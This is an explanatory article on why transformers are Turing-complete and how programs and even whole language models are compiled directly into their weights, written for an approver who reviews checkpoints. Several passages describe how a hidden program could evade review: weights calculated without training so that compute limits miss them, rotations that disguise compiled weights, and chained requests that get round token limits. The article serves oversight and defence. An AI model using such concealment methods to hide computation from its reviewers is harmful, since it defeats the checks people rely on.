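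Counting alone ignores order, so such a network cannot recognise palindromes. Jiang and colleagues restore order with a relative position encoding, which adjusts attention according to the relative positions of two tokens. The same encoding works for every machine. They trained small models on tasks such as recognising primes and multiplying, with inputs of up to 100 tokens, and tested them on inputs of up to 300. On binary numbers, the models with this encoding scored 100% at every length, while those without it scored at most 0.4% on inputs longer than the training ones. However, the method is impractically slow for running programs, because a counter machine stores a tape as one large number, which can reach about 10^30 for a tape of 100 binary digits.

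Brösamle and Eckstein come closest to a network someone could run. They use softmax attention and allow for rounding, but let the depth and width grow slowly with the length of the run. Each position is written in binary, with one digit per entry of the token's state, so 20 entries cover a million positions. The network finds the latest write to a cell by binary search, which takes one layer per digit. Every stored value is −1, 0 or 1, and a small extra block after each attention step corrects errors of up to a quarter. They calculate that bfloat16, a 16-bit format common on AI chips, is precise enough for contexts of around 10^38 tokens. They also wrote software that turns a Turing machine into a working transformer, and tested it on random machines.

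In the second construction, the network occasionally writes a summary giving the state, the tape and the head's position, and the software discards everything before it. If a summary takes 1,000 tokens and the network works for about 1,000 steps between summaries, the summaries only double the number of tokens. The context window has to hold just one summary and the steps that follow it.

Brösamle and Eckstein's comparison shows what each method costs for a machine that takes t steps and uses s cells:

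| Proof | Attention | What grows with longer runs, apart from the window | Tokens written | Window needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pérez and co-authors | Hard | Precision, with log t | About t | About t |
| Merrill and Sabharwal | Hard | Precision, with log t | About t | About t |
| Li and Wang, first proof | Hard | Position encoding only | About t × s | About s |
| Li and Wang, second proof | Hard | Position encoding only | About t × s^c | About s |
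| Jiang and colleagues | Softmax | Precision, with t | Exponential in t | Exponential in t |
| Brösamle and Eckstein, full log | Softmax | Depth and width, with log t | About t | About t |
| Brösamle and Eckstein, summaries | Softmax | Depth and width, with log s | About t | About s |

These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that ordinary training on text would find them. Training on a specific algorithm can work surprisingly well, however. Brösamle and Eckstein trained small models to imitate a step-by-step search for Sudoku solutions. A 12-layer model learned from puzzles that took at most 4,096 tokens. With the help of summaries, it then solved 92 of the 100 hardest test puzzles, which took between 1 and 9 million tokens each. That works out to fewer than one fatal mistake per ten million tokens.

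### Memory outside the network

A small or ordinary network can also become universal if the software around it provides memory. In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans (2023) used Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google language model with 540 billion weights. Without changing the weights, he connected the model to a memory that stores values under names and programmed the combination with a fixed set of prompts. The combined system simulates U15,2, a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols. A universal machine reads the description of any other machine from its tape and carries it out, so the model with this memory can in principle run any program. U15,2 has at most 30 rules, few enough for an experimenter to check that the model gets each one right. Cui, Wei and He (2026) point out in *Position* that Schuurmans's paper tests the individual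 steps on a real model but does not prove how a transformer performs them.

*Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans et al., 2024) then removed the separate memory. It used Gemini 1.5 Pro, again with its original weights. The text serves as a queue. The model reads the tokens at the front, the software appends the model's output to the end, and the window moves forward. This is a Lag system, a type of machine that mathematicians already knew to be universal. The paper derives a Lag system with 2,027 rules from U15,2 and gives a single prompt that makes the model apply every rule correctly. The text outside the window still has to be stored, and it serves as the memory.

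How the software manages the text makes a large difference. Cui and colleagues compare systems in which the network, its precision and its window all stay fixed:

| What the software does with text that outgrows the window | Most that the whole system can do |
|---|---|
| Replaces old text with a summary that fits in the window | What a finite automaton can |
| Moves the window along and appends one token per pass | What a Turing machine can with memory proportional to the input |
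| Moves the window along and appends up to two tokens per pass | Anything a Turing machine can |
| Lets the network read and write a separate memory | Anything a Turing machine can |

The second and third rows differ because only one allows the queue to grow. Each pass removes one token from the front, so a system that appends one token can never hold more than it started with, while a system that appends two can hold as much as it needs. Both need a window of only two tokens, so the network can be tiny.

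The first row is consistent with Brösamle and Eckstein, whose summaries let a transformer simulate any Turing machine. They choose a larger network and window for a machine that needs more memory, while Cui and colleagues hold both fixed. A fixed window limits the size of the summary, and therefore the memory.

An "agent" is a model that software calls repeatedly, usually with stored notes and tools. In *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove that agents are Turing-complete even when their transformers have finite precision and their tools do only simple jobs such as copying text in and out of memory. They also compared two arrangements on 1,300 arithmetic expressions. In one, a model had to answer in a single response, with written reasoning allowed. In the other, the same model picked one operation at a time, computed it, and let software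 write the result back into the expression. On expressions with 30 operations, the second arrangement was 18 to 35 percentage points more accurate across three models. On short expressions it was sometimes no better or worse, because every extra call could go wrong.

Cui and colleagues note that if the tools include a Python interpreter, the system is Turing-complete whatever the network is. An approver who examines only the weights would then miss the interpreter, which is what gives the system this capability.

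### The objection that real context windows are finite

Cui and colleagues argue that most of these proofs do not show that a deployed model is Turing-complete. A Turing-complete system must accept inputs of any length, but a deployed model has a fixed window and fixed precision. Proofs that let either grow describe a family of networks, one for each length of run, like the circuit families that define TC0. Qiao and colleagues also prove that no single network with fixed precision can evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length, even with a chain of thought. On long enough inputs, the network's position encodings start to repeat and small attention weights round to zero.

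The objection that a finite window makes the model a finite automaton is correct, but it applies to every physical computer. A window of a million tokens, with a vocabulary of 100,000, can hold 10^5,000,000 different texts. A deterministic model that sees nothing else must eventually repeat itself, and Schuurmans notes that it is equivalent to a finite automaton. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory is also a finite automaton, with about 10^38,500,000,000 states, and it still runs ordinary programs. The finite window limits how much memory a program can use. A million tokens of 17 bits each come to about 2 megabytes, roughly what a home computer had in the late 1980s. The weights act as a second, read-only memory that can hold the program.

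The results about families are the ones an approver can use, because every request covers a run of limited length and a dishonest applicant needs only a network large enough for that run. If Brösamle and Eckstein's calculation is right, precision is no obstacle either.

A finite window can limit the number of steps as well. If the software stops when a million-token window is full, a network that writes one token per machine step can simulate fewer than a million steps. If the software moves the window along or continues from a summary, the memory stays the same size but the run can go on indefinitely.

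Qiao and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, training has zero probability of producing weights that simulate particular machines exactly on inputs of every length. This does not prevent an applicant from hiding a program, because the applicant can calculate the weights without training and only needs them to work up to some length.

### What an approver should ask about the loop

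A checkpoint that is harmless in one setting can be a general-purpose computer in another. If it gets one pass per input, it can compute only what fits in that pass. If its output is fed back to it, it can do at least as many sequential steps as it writes tokens. If it also has external memory, only chip time and memory size limit it. A request to "run this network" therefore needs to specify the maximum number of tokens per run, what the software does when the context window is full, and which memory and tools the network can reach.

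The software that feeds the network's output back to it is easier to check than the weights, because it is ordinary code and usually short. The approver should require a fixed token limit rather than accept a description of when the program will finish. Turing proved that no general method can tell whether any given program will halt. If the system has finite memory, the question can be answered in principle, but doing so could require following the run through an impractically large number of states.

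A token limit on each run does not limit the total number of sequential steps if someone can feed the output of one run into another. A user can paste the summary from one run into the next request, and a short script can do this thousands of times a day. Even an image classifier that makes a single pass per input becomes part of a longer computation if a script outside the data centre turns its outputs into new inputs. To enforce a limit on sequential steps, the approver has to count tokens across all requests that might be part of the same computation, or control what leaves the data centre and comes back.

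## How a program is compiled into weights

An ordinary compiler translates a written program into instructions for a processor. A handful of research compilers instead translate a short program into a checkpoint, by calculating the weights that make a transformer carry it out. This involves no training, so a limit on training FLOP would not apply to the result. These compilers have to produce every weight, whereas most of the proofs about Turing machines only show that suitable weights exist.

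### RASP, a language limited to what layers can do

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language, which underlies much of this work. RASP gives the programmer only operations that a transformer's layers can perform. Every variable in a RASP program is a list with one entry per input token. A program starts from two such lists, the tokens and their positions, counted from 0.

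Elementwise operations change each entry without using entries at other positions. For example, adding 1 to the positions 0, 1, 2 gives 1, 2, 3. In a transformer, a feed-forward block performs these operations.

Moving information between positions takes two operations, which together correspond to attention. The first, select, takes a list of keys, a list of queries and a test, and applies the test to every pair. With keys 0, 1, 2, queries 1, 2, 3 and the test "the key is less than the query", select returns this table:

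| | Key 0 | Key 1 | Key 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query 1 | true | false | false |
| Query 2 | true | true | false |
| Query 3 | true | true | true |

The second operation, aggregate, takes such a table and a list of values, and averages the values marked true in each row. For the values 10, 20, 30 it returns 10, 15, 20. If each row has a single true entry, aggregate copies a value from one position to another. To reverse a word, for example, each position selects the position equally far from the other end and copies its letter.

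RASP also has an operation that counts the true entries in each row, though programmers could build it from the others. With the test "same letter", it gives 1, 1, 2, 2, 1 for "hello".

RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a standard transformer cannot repeat a layer as often as the input requires. Anyone with a RASP program can therefore work out how many layers it needs. Reversing and sorting take two layers each, and listing tokens by frequency takes three. Weiss and colleagues trained transformers of the predicted sizes on eight tasks, and the best networks scored at least 99.5% on seven and 96% on the frequency task.

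Smaller networks without the second layer averaged 23.1% accuracy at reversing, down from 99.9%, but still averaged 99.0% at sorting. The smaller sorting networks had apparently learned to count how often each letter of a small alphabet occurs, which is enough to write out the sorted list. The number of layers in a written program is therefore only an upper limit on how many the task needs, and an approver shouldn't assume that a network with fewer layers can't do the same job.

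### The six stages of Tracr

Weiss and colleagues left the calculation of actual weights to others. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, supplied it with a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformers. Their main example has three lines and computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x", including the current one:

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
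frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The compiler works in six stages:

1. **Tracing the program.** Tracr draws a graph of which results depend on which. Here `is_x` depends on the tokens, `prevs` on the positions, and `frac_prevs` on both `is_x` and `prevs`.
2. **Inferring the possible values.** The programmer states the vocabulary and the maximum input length. From these, Tracr works out which values each variable can take. A categorical variable, such as the token, gets one number for each possible value, and exactly one of these numbers is 1. A numerical variable, such as a fraction, gets a single number.
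3. **Translating each operation.** The elementwise test `is_x` becomes a feed-forward block. The select and aggregate lines together become one attention head, which is a single set of attention matrices.
4. **Laying out the layers.** The attention head averages `is_x`, so `is_x` has to come first. But each layer starts with attention, so Tracr puts `is_x` in the feed-forward block of layer 1 and the head in layer 2. The other two blocks do nothing.
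5. **Reserving space.** Each variable gets its own places in each token's state. A block adds its output to the state, so it can fill in one variable and leave the rest unchanged.
6. **Writing the matrices.** Tracr combines blocks that run side by side, splits the attention matrices into the form that transformer code uses, and fills the remaining entries with zeros.

The weights come from formulas and lookup tables throughout, and DeepMind's documentation for Tracr notes that the process needs no gradient descent.

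### Five tokens worked by hand

The compiled model uses 14 numbers per token, of which 12 describe the input. Take the five tokens "start, x, a, c, x", where "start" is a marker that Tracr requires at the beginning of every input. Without the places that this input never uses, 11 numbers are enough. Before the first layer, the states are:

| Token | x | a | c | start | pos. 0 | pos. 1 | pos. 2 | pos. 3 | constant | is_x | fraction |
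|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The feed-forward block in layer 1 has two matrices. The first is a column of 11 numbers, with a 1 for "x" and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying the five states by this column gives 0, 1, 0, 0, 1. The next step sets negative results to zero, which changes nothing here. The second is a row of 11 numbers with a single 1, which adds the five results to the "is_x" column.

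In layer 2, a matrix of scores determines which tokens attention averages over. It has 11 rows, for the state of the token that receives information, and 11 columns, for the state of the token that supplies it. All its nonzero entries are in this part:

| | pos. 0 | pos. 1 | pos. 2 | pos. 3 | start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pos. 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| pos. 1 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| pos. 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
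| pos. 3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

The first four rows are the select table for "at or before this position", with 100 for true. The token "a" has a 1 for position 1 and a 1 for the constant, so its scores come from those two rows. Its scores are 50 for the start marker, 100 for the first "x", 100 for itself, and 0 for the two later tokens.

Softmax turns scores into shares by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Since e^100 is about 5 × 10^21 times as large as e^50, the first "x" and the "a" get half each and the other tokens get practically nothing. The start marker's 50 matters only when a token selects nothing. Nearly all of that token's attention then goes to the marker, where it does no harm, instead of spreading evenly over the whole input.

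The last matrix has a single 1, which copies the average of "is_x" into the "fraction" column. The results match those that Lindner and colleagues give:

| Token | Share given to start, x, a, c, x | Average of 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| start | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| x | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| a | 0, 1/2, 1/2, 0, 0 | 1/2 |
| c | 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0 | 1/3 |
| x | 0, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 1/2 |

These four matrices have 264 entries, 14 of them nonzero. Moving the 1 in the first column from "x" to "a" would make the same code measure the fraction of "a" instead.

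### Sorting and bracket checking

Lindner and colleagues compiled programs for all the tasks in the RASP paper, though they had to rewrite a few. To sort a list of different numbers, the compiled network counts how many numbers are smaller than each one and uses that count as the number's position in the sorted list. In the list 7, 2, 5, two numbers are smaller than 7, so 7 goes to position 2, counting from 0.

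Attention computes averages, so the network has to work out a count from an average. For each number, attention selects the smaller numbers and the start marker, and averages a value that is 1 at the marker and 0 everywhere else. If w numbers are smaller, the average is 1/(1 + w). For the 7 in the example, it is 1/3. A feed-forward block then takes the reciprocal and subtracts 1, which gives 2. The whole sort takes two attention blocks and one feed-forward block. For lists with repeated numbers, another version breaks ties by adding a small multiple of each number's position.

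The bracket checker includes the fraction program. At each position, it subtracts the fraction of closing brackets so far from the fraction of opening ones. Brackets of one kind balance if this difference is never negative and ends at zero.

### Compressing the compiled network

Compiled weights waste space in the state, because every variable keeps its own places through all the layers, even where no block uses it. Trained networks seem to use superposition, which means storing more variables than the state has numbers by letting the variables overlap. Reading one variable then picks up a little of the others, which does no harm if the overlapping variables rarely matter at the same time.

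Lindner and colleagues compressed compiled networks. They added one matrix that compresses the blocks' outputs into a shorter state, and used its transpose to expand that state whenever a block reads it. They left the compiled weights fixed and trained only this matrix, both to produce correct final outputs and to match the original network after every layer. Each run took one to four hours on two CPU cores.

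The fraction program worked about as well with 6 numbers per token as with the original 14, and got worse below 6. In a version with 8 numbers, the token "x", the variable `is_x` and the result were mostly stored separately. The network dropped the tokens "a", "b" and "c", which the program never needs to tell apart. The positions shared space, as the theory of superposition would predict, because each token has only one position. The token "x" and `is_x` also shared some space, because they carry almost the same information.

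The compressed network for the sorting program sorted almost perfectly, but its layers no longer produced the same numbers as the original's. Their average cosine similarity was about 0.8, where 1 means that two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The original network stored each target position as a 1 in one of several places, whereas the compressed network seemed to store it as the size of a single number. Training a single matrix had made the compiler's labels inaccurate descriptions of the weights, even though the training rewarded agreement with the original at every layer.

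Disguising compiled weights takes even less effort than compressing them. Lindner and colleagues point out that a compiled network can be obscured by rotating its state. Suppose two neighbouring places in the state hold 1 and 0. After a rotation by 45 degrees, they hold about 0.71 and 0.71, and the next block applies a matrix that reverses the rotation. The outputs are the same except for rounding. Rotating the whole state fills most of the zeros in the matrices with ordinary-looking decimals. A network without the clean, sparse weights that Tracr produces may therefore still contain a compiled program.

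### Limits of RASP and Tracr

RASP has no loops, so a program performs the same operations on every input of a given length. Attention in RASP either selects a token or ignores it, while real models often give tokens varying amounts of attention. RASP programs also return one definite answer, whereas a language model gives a probability for every possible next token. Lindner and colleagues expect nobody will ever compile a full language model with Tracr, although there are other ways to build one language model into another's weights.

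Tracr's encoding also restricts it to small vocabularies and short inputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of a million, the fraction program would need about 1.1 million numbers per token, compared with 8,192 in a model the shape of Llama 70B. Functions of two categorical variables scale worse, because the feed-forward block needs a separate hidden unit for every pair of values, which means a million units for two variables with 1,000 values each.

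These size limits come from the encoding, not from transformers themselves. Brösamle and Eckstein's binary positions, for example, take up far less space. An approver who relied on how much space Tracr needs would underestimate what a better compiler could fit into the same network.

### Loops and Turing machines

*ALTA* (2025) introduced a language and compiler, inspired by RASP and Tracr, that add loops. ALTA can compile a program to a Universal Transformer, a kind of looped transformer. For example, a program can check whether a list contains an odd number of 1s by reading one entry per repeat of a loop and flipping a stored bit whenever the entry is 1. Without a loop, this method would need a new layer for every entry, but a Universal Transformer can reuse one stored layer for all of them. According to *ALTA*, other researchers had already obtained some kinds of loop from RASP by running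 the program in a decoding loop and using the output tokens as a scratchpad.

Bates (2026), in *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks*, goes further and compiles any Turing machine. The user gives the library, which is built on the widely used neural network software PyTorch, the machine's table of rules and its halting states. Without any training, the library returns a transformer or a recurrent network (an older design that updates a single state at every step).

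Bates's main example is a machine that checks brackets, with 6 states, 5 symbols and an allowance of 100 steps. It turns each matched pair of brackets into asterisks, then checks that none are left over. The input "()" takes it nine steps. In the transformer version, each forward pass performs one step on a state of 59 numbers:

- A feed-forward block looks up the rule. It has 30 AND gates, one for each pair of machine state and symbol. Only the gate for the current pair gives 1, and a second matrix turns that 1 into the next state, the symbol to write and the direction to move.
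- Seven one-digit adders, built from logic gates, update the head's position in binary. For a move to the left they add a row of seven 1s, which has the same effect as subtracting 1.
- Nine attention blocks search the record of earlier steps. One checks whether the head has visited the new cell before, seven find the latest visit by binary search, and one fetches the symbol written there. A tenth reads the original input.
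- The last feed-forward blocks choose the latest written symbol if there is one, and otherwise the original symbol or a blank.

Bates's transformer would not run in ordinary language-model software, because it adds its whole 59-number state to its record after each step, whereas a decoding loop feeds only a token back to the model. An approver who reads the code would see this difference. Brösamle and Eckstein's constructions write tokens, so their feedback looks more like a language model's.

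The recurrent network has no record to search. It uses two stacks instead of a tape, and stores each stack of 0s and 1s as a single fraction. An empty stack is 0, and pushing the digit a onto a stack with value v gives

(v + 2a + 1) / 4.

Pushing 1 onto an empty stack gives 3/4, and pushing 0 onto that gives 7/16. The top digit is 1 when the value is at least 1/2, and 7/16 is less than 1/2, so the top digit here is 0. Removing the top digit a from a stack with value v gives 4v − 2a − 1, which turns 7/16 back into 3/4. With exact fractions, a stack could grow forever and still fit in one number.

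### What "correct by construction" leaves out

A trained network may pass many tests and still fail on the next input. Compiled weights come with an argument that the network is correct on every permitted input. Each block performs one known step correctly if its inputs are correct, and the first block's inputs are correct, so the whole network is correct. Bates calls such networks correct by construction, though the guarantee has several conditions.

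Correct compilation only ensures that the network does what the program does, and the program may itself be wrong. A RASP program by Weiss and colleagues checks round and curly brackets separately, so it accepts "({)}" as balanced. That suits the puzzle they wrote it for but would be a mistake in a tool for checking computer code. A network compiled from the program would make the same mistake every time.

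The guarantee also holds only within the limits set before compilation. Tracr's formulas cover only the stated vocabulary and length, and Bates's example covers only 100 steps. Tracr rejects most programs it cannot handle, but its checks miss a few unsupported features, and it then produces wrong weights without an error message. Tracr's weights are also designed for a transformer without layer normalisation, so loading them unchanged into most current language models would break the program.

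A compiled network can fail if its values are not precise enough. Tracr uses its factor of 100 to make softmax give unselected tokens negligible attention. With a factor of 10, the fraction at the first "x" in the worked example would be 0.993 instead of 1, and a later step that tested for exactly 1 would fail. Rounding can also break the counting trick. A number with 299 smaller numbers in the list gets an average of 1/300, and the next larger number gets 1/301. In the 16-bit format bfloat16, both round to the same value, so the network would send both numbers to the same position.

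A compact version of Bates's recurrent network multiplies by 40 instead of 4 when it removes a digit, and any rounding error grows by the same factor. Even with 64-bit numbers, this version becomes unreliable after eight or nine removals, which is just enough for an input of eight brackets. There is a proof that this type of network can simulate any Turing machine, but this version cannot check a long line of brackets.

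An approver should not count on rounding errors to spoil a hidden program. Bates's transformer uses only 0s and 1s for its data, and its results are exact in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Designers can also build in a repair step. *Loom* (Turkcan, 2026) compiles a processor into a transformer's weights, and the transformer's last layer corrects small drifts in stored values by pushing them back to −1 or 1.

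### Training a network that can be read as a program

The reverse process turns trained weights into a program. Friedman, Wettig and Chen built on Tracr to do this in *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023). They restricted each part of a transformer to the kinds of operations RASP allows, trained it on examples in the usual way, then automatically converted the finished weights into readable code. The method cannot convert an ordinary trained checkpoint, because it depends on the restrictions being in place from the start of training.

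Compiled weights have a known structure, which makes them good test cases for interpretability tools. *Decompiling Tracr Transformers* describes a model trained to translate Tracr's weights back into RASP code, which it did reasonably well. Because the model learned from Tracr's output, this result is only weak evidence that it would work on weights from another compiler or weights that someone has rotated.

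Training can also put a chosen program into a network. Weiss and colleagues took three of their harder RASP programs and trained transformers to give the right answers and match each program's attention patterns. All three networks scored above 99%, and their attention patterns resembled the programs'. Gradient descent produced their weights, as it does for any other trained model. An accurate record that a checkpoint came from training therefore doesn't rule out that someone chose its program in advance. To judge that, the approver would also need to know what the training rewarded.

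## Processors and language models built into another model's weights

Tracr calculates a new set of weights for every program. A processor built into the weights requires only one such calculation, because it can then run any program it receives as data. In 2023 such a processor was a theoretical construction. By late 2026 anyone could download a working language model with a processor built into the same checkpoint, and two researchers had built one language model directly into another.

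### A computer with one instruction

In *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (2023), Giannou and colleagues designed a transformer that works as a simple computer when software feeds its whole output back in as the next input. They compare the input to a punch card. One part lists the program's instructions, and another is memory that the network can read and overwrite. In a decoding loop, by contrast, the network can only add tokens to a text.

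The simplest version has a single instruction, SUBLEQ, which stands for "subtract and branch if less than or equal to zero". The instruction names two memory cells, a and b, and a place in the program, c. The computer subtracts the number in cell a from the number in cell b and stores the result in b. If the result is zero or negative, it jumps to instruction c, and otherwise it goes on to the next instruction. With enough memory, this is sufficient for any program. Adding 3 and 5, for example, takes three instructions and a spare cell that starts at 0:

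| Step | Cell A | Cell B | Spare cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Subtract A from the spare cell | 3 | 5 | −3 |
| Subtract the spare cell from B | 3 | 8 | −3 |
| Subtract the spare cell from itself | 3 | 8 | 0 |

(Each jump leads to the next instruction anyway, so the jumps make no difference here.)

*Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* describes a looped transformer with 13 layers that can run a range of iterative algorithms. Depending on the input, the same fixed weights can act as a calculator, a small linear algebra library, or a training algorithm that uses backpropagation, the method behind the backward pass in training. This is an example of the loophole mentioned earlier, because the network can run a training algorithm on numbers in its input even though the code contains no backward pass.

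Papailiopoulos, one of the paper's co-authors, later found in *Can You Train a Computer?* that gradient descent can produce such a computer too. The trained transformer runs SUBLEQ programs in a limited memory. It ran programs it had never seen in training, including ones for division and square roots, with over 99.5% accuracy. Papailiopoulos doesn't consider it a practical processor, and even a 0.5% error rate would ruin most long calculations. Compiled processors avoid this problem and can also have more instructions. For example, Turkcan fitted 22 into the 8 layers of Loom.

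### Percepta's WebAssembly interpreter

In March 2026 the AI company Percepta announced a transformer that runs ordinary C programs. Tzamos (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Computers?*, explains that its weights contain an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level instruction set that compilers can target from C and C++. The network has 7 layers and a state of 36 numbers per token. Going by the published code, its layers hold about 64,000 weights, roughly a millionth as many as Llama 70B.

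To add 3 and 5, the network receives a program of four instructions: store 3, store 5, add, and output the result. It carries them out by writing tokens in a decoding loop. Each instruction takes at most five tokens. Four hold a 32-bit number, 8 bits each, and the fifth records how the machine's state has changed.

Like the simulated Turing machines described earlier, the network keeps a log of changes. It multiplies the average of the changes so far by the number of tokens to get their sum, which it uses to find its place in the program.

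The network also has to find what the log says about a particular memory cell. Each token that writes to cell j stores the pair of numbers (2j, −j²), called its key. To read cell i, the network forms the query (i, 1). The match score is the first number of the key times i, plus the second number times 1:

2ij − j² = i² − (i − j)²

The term (i − j)² is zero when j = i and positive for any other whole number j, so the score is highest for the right cell. For i = 3, the scores are:

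| Cell j | Key | Score for the query (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, −1) | 5 |
| 2 | (4, −4) | 8 |
| 3 | (6, −9) | 9 |
| 4 | (8, −16) | 8 |
| 5 | (10, −25) | 5 |

A circulating copy of the article omits the minus sign and gives the keys as (2j, j²). With those keys, cell 4 would score 40 and cell 3 would score 27, so the network would read cell 4 instead of cell 3.

The right cell always scores exactly 1 higher than its neighbours, but the scores grow with the square of i. A 32-bit floating-point number cannot represent every whole number above 4,096² (about 16.8 million), so this lookup needs 64-bit numbers or a different encoding for cells beyond 4,096.

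Keys with only two numbers make the search fast. Standard attention compares the query with every earlier token, so each step takes longer as the log grows. Two-number keys can be treated as points on a plane and the query as a direction. The best match is the point furthest in that direction, which must be on the convex hull, the outline a rubber band would form around all the points. Percepta's software updates the hull as the network writes tokens, and searches it in a number of steps that grows with the logarithm of the log's length. For a million tokens, that means around 20 steps instead of a million, ignoring constant factors. Tzamos reports more than 30,000 tokens per second on an ordinary CPU. The network ran a Sudoku solver and completed a famously hard puzzle in under three minutes.

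The transformer is standard, but its speed depends on the special search software, which an approver could find in the code. Percepta's version uses hard attention for simplicity, but Tzamos explains that the same search could approximate softmax attention by finding the few best matches and applying softmax only to those.

Tzamos wants language models to calculate exactly without calling an outside tool, and argues that this would be more transparent because every step appears in the output. But Percepta's prototype is far too small to be a useful language model, and it left open whether a processor and a capable language model could work in the same network.

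### Qwenputer, a language model with its own processor

In *Qwenputer*, from October, Agrawal (2026) added 11 layers in front of Qwen3.5-4B, a 32-layer language model by the Chinese company Alibaba with about 4 billion weights. A compiler calculated all the weights of the new layers, which together form a 32-bit processor that uses RISC-V, an open instruction set found in many real chips. The processor can run programs in C and in MicroPython, a small version of Python.

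The processor uses Qwen3.5's Gated DeltaNet layers, which make up three quarters of the model's attention layers, for its memory. Each attention head in these layers keeps a table of numbers and updates it at every token, rather than looking back at every earlier token. The table stays the same size however long the text gets.

Two settings control the update. The gate g determines how much of the old table survives, and the write strength β determines how far the new value replaces the old one. If the network writes the value v to a single row, that row becomes

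(1 − β) × g × old value + β × v,

and every other row is multiplied by g. Suppose a row holds 10 and the network writes 20 to it. With a gate of 0.9 and a write strength of 0.5, the row ends up at 0.5 × 0.9 × 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 14.5, and all the other rows lose a tenth of their value. A language model can work with such blurred memories, but a processor can't. Agrawal's compiled layers set both numbers to 1, so the row becomes exactly 20 and the others don't change. The table then works like a computer's memory, with row numbers as addresses.

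The processor runs while the model generates tokens. For each instruction, the network writes a few tokens that identify a memory row, give its new value and mark the end of the instruction. The processor passes the official RISC-V tests. Agrawal found no errors in a run of 18 million instructions, during which no other machine corrected it.

Qwen can use the processor without any further training, because its original training taught it to call outside tools. It writes a request in the usual format, and the processor's layers do the calculation and write the answer where a tool's response would normally appear. On three sets of arithmetic problems, this worked about as well as giving the original model a real Python tool:

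| Problem set | Qwen alone | Qwen with Python | Qwenputer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division of large numbers | 72.5% | 95% | 97.5% |
| Multiplication of large numbers | 55% | 100% | 97.5% |
| Longer mixed multiplication and division | 90% | 97.5% | 100% |

Each set has only 40 problems, so the last two columns never differ by more than one problem. Agrawal's chart also includes a perfect score on another arithmetic test, but that result came from an earlier version with a much simpler processor, according to PyTorchKR's *Qwenputer, Gated DeltaNet 상태를 RAM으로 취급하여 가중치에 RISC-V CPU를 넣은 실험적 모델* (2026).

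Agrawal's statement that Qwenputer needs no external runtime is true only of the calculation itself. As PyTorchKR points out, the system doesn't run without a small driver program, which loads the processor's basic software into the DeltaNet memory and keeps the processor's tokens out of Qwen's own layers. An approver who examined only the checkpoint would miss the driver, but it is ordinary code that an inspector can read.

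### Games, graphics and a first inner model

Other people adapted the method within days. Drew Breunig built nesformer, which puts the processor of the Nintendo Entertainment System, a 1980s games console, into the weights of Qwen3.5-4B. It can play *Super Mario Bros.*, though very slowly. Willison (2026) reproduces the prompts that Breunig gave to Anthropic's AI model Opus 5.5. In the first, Breunig told the model to read Agrawal's article and code and explore whether the same technique would work for the console. In the second, Breunig told it to go ahead, "just for fun", and added that the result didn't need to be fast. Opus also found and used a set of public tests for the console's processor.

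Nesformer appeared eight days after Agrawal's article. Compiling a processor into a language model was still a new result, but someone could already have an AI model do much of the work. An approver therefore can't assume that only a few specialists could prepare such a checkpoint.

Qwenputer itself runs the first level of the shooter *Doom*, also very slowly (Tom's Hardware, *AI model gets a 32-bit RISC-V CPU compiled directly into its weights*). Another developer gave the smaller Qwen3.5-2B a built-in processor that carries out instructions in several parallel lanes, as a graphics chip does.

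Agrawal's next project, QwenPU, matters more for an approver because it runs one language model inside another. The inner model, stories260K, has 260,000 weights and writes simple children's stories. It runs as a C program on a processor built into the weights of the outer model, Qwen3.5-4B. QwenPU adds a vector unit to the processor. This unit applies the same operation to several numbers at once, and neural networks consist largely of such operations.

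Each of these levels adds work. QwenPU needs about 53,000 tokens from the host model for one token of the inner model, or about 25,000 per character of the story. At that rate, a 300-character story takes 7.5 million host tokens.

### How LM² compiles a language model directly

In *LM²*, Chawla and Dhiman (2026) removed the processor and compiled the inner model directly into the host's layers. One forward pass of the host then produces one character of the story. Their main version uses Qwen3.5-0.8B as the host, which has about 800 million weights.

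The host calculates in bfloat16, which can represent every whole number from −256 to 256, but not every larger one. For example, 257 becomes 256. An ordinary neural network adds up many products of decimal numbers, and the host would round these sums differently from the original network. The differences could build up until the inner model chose a different character. Chawla and Dhiman avoided this by training an inner model that uses only small whole numbers.

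Each neuron in the inner model's hidden layers adds up its inputs to a whole number z. It outputs 1 if z is at least some threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. The host has no such on-off neurons, but it can produce the same result with two units that set negative numbers to zero. Writing relu(a) for a if a is positive and 0 otherwise, the output is

relu(z − θ + 1) − relu(z − θ).

If the threshold is 5, a sum of 4 gives 0 − 0 = 0, a sum of 5 gives 1 − 0 = 1, and a sum of 9 gives 5 − 4 = 1. The formula depends on z being a whole number, since a sum of 4.5 would give 0.5.

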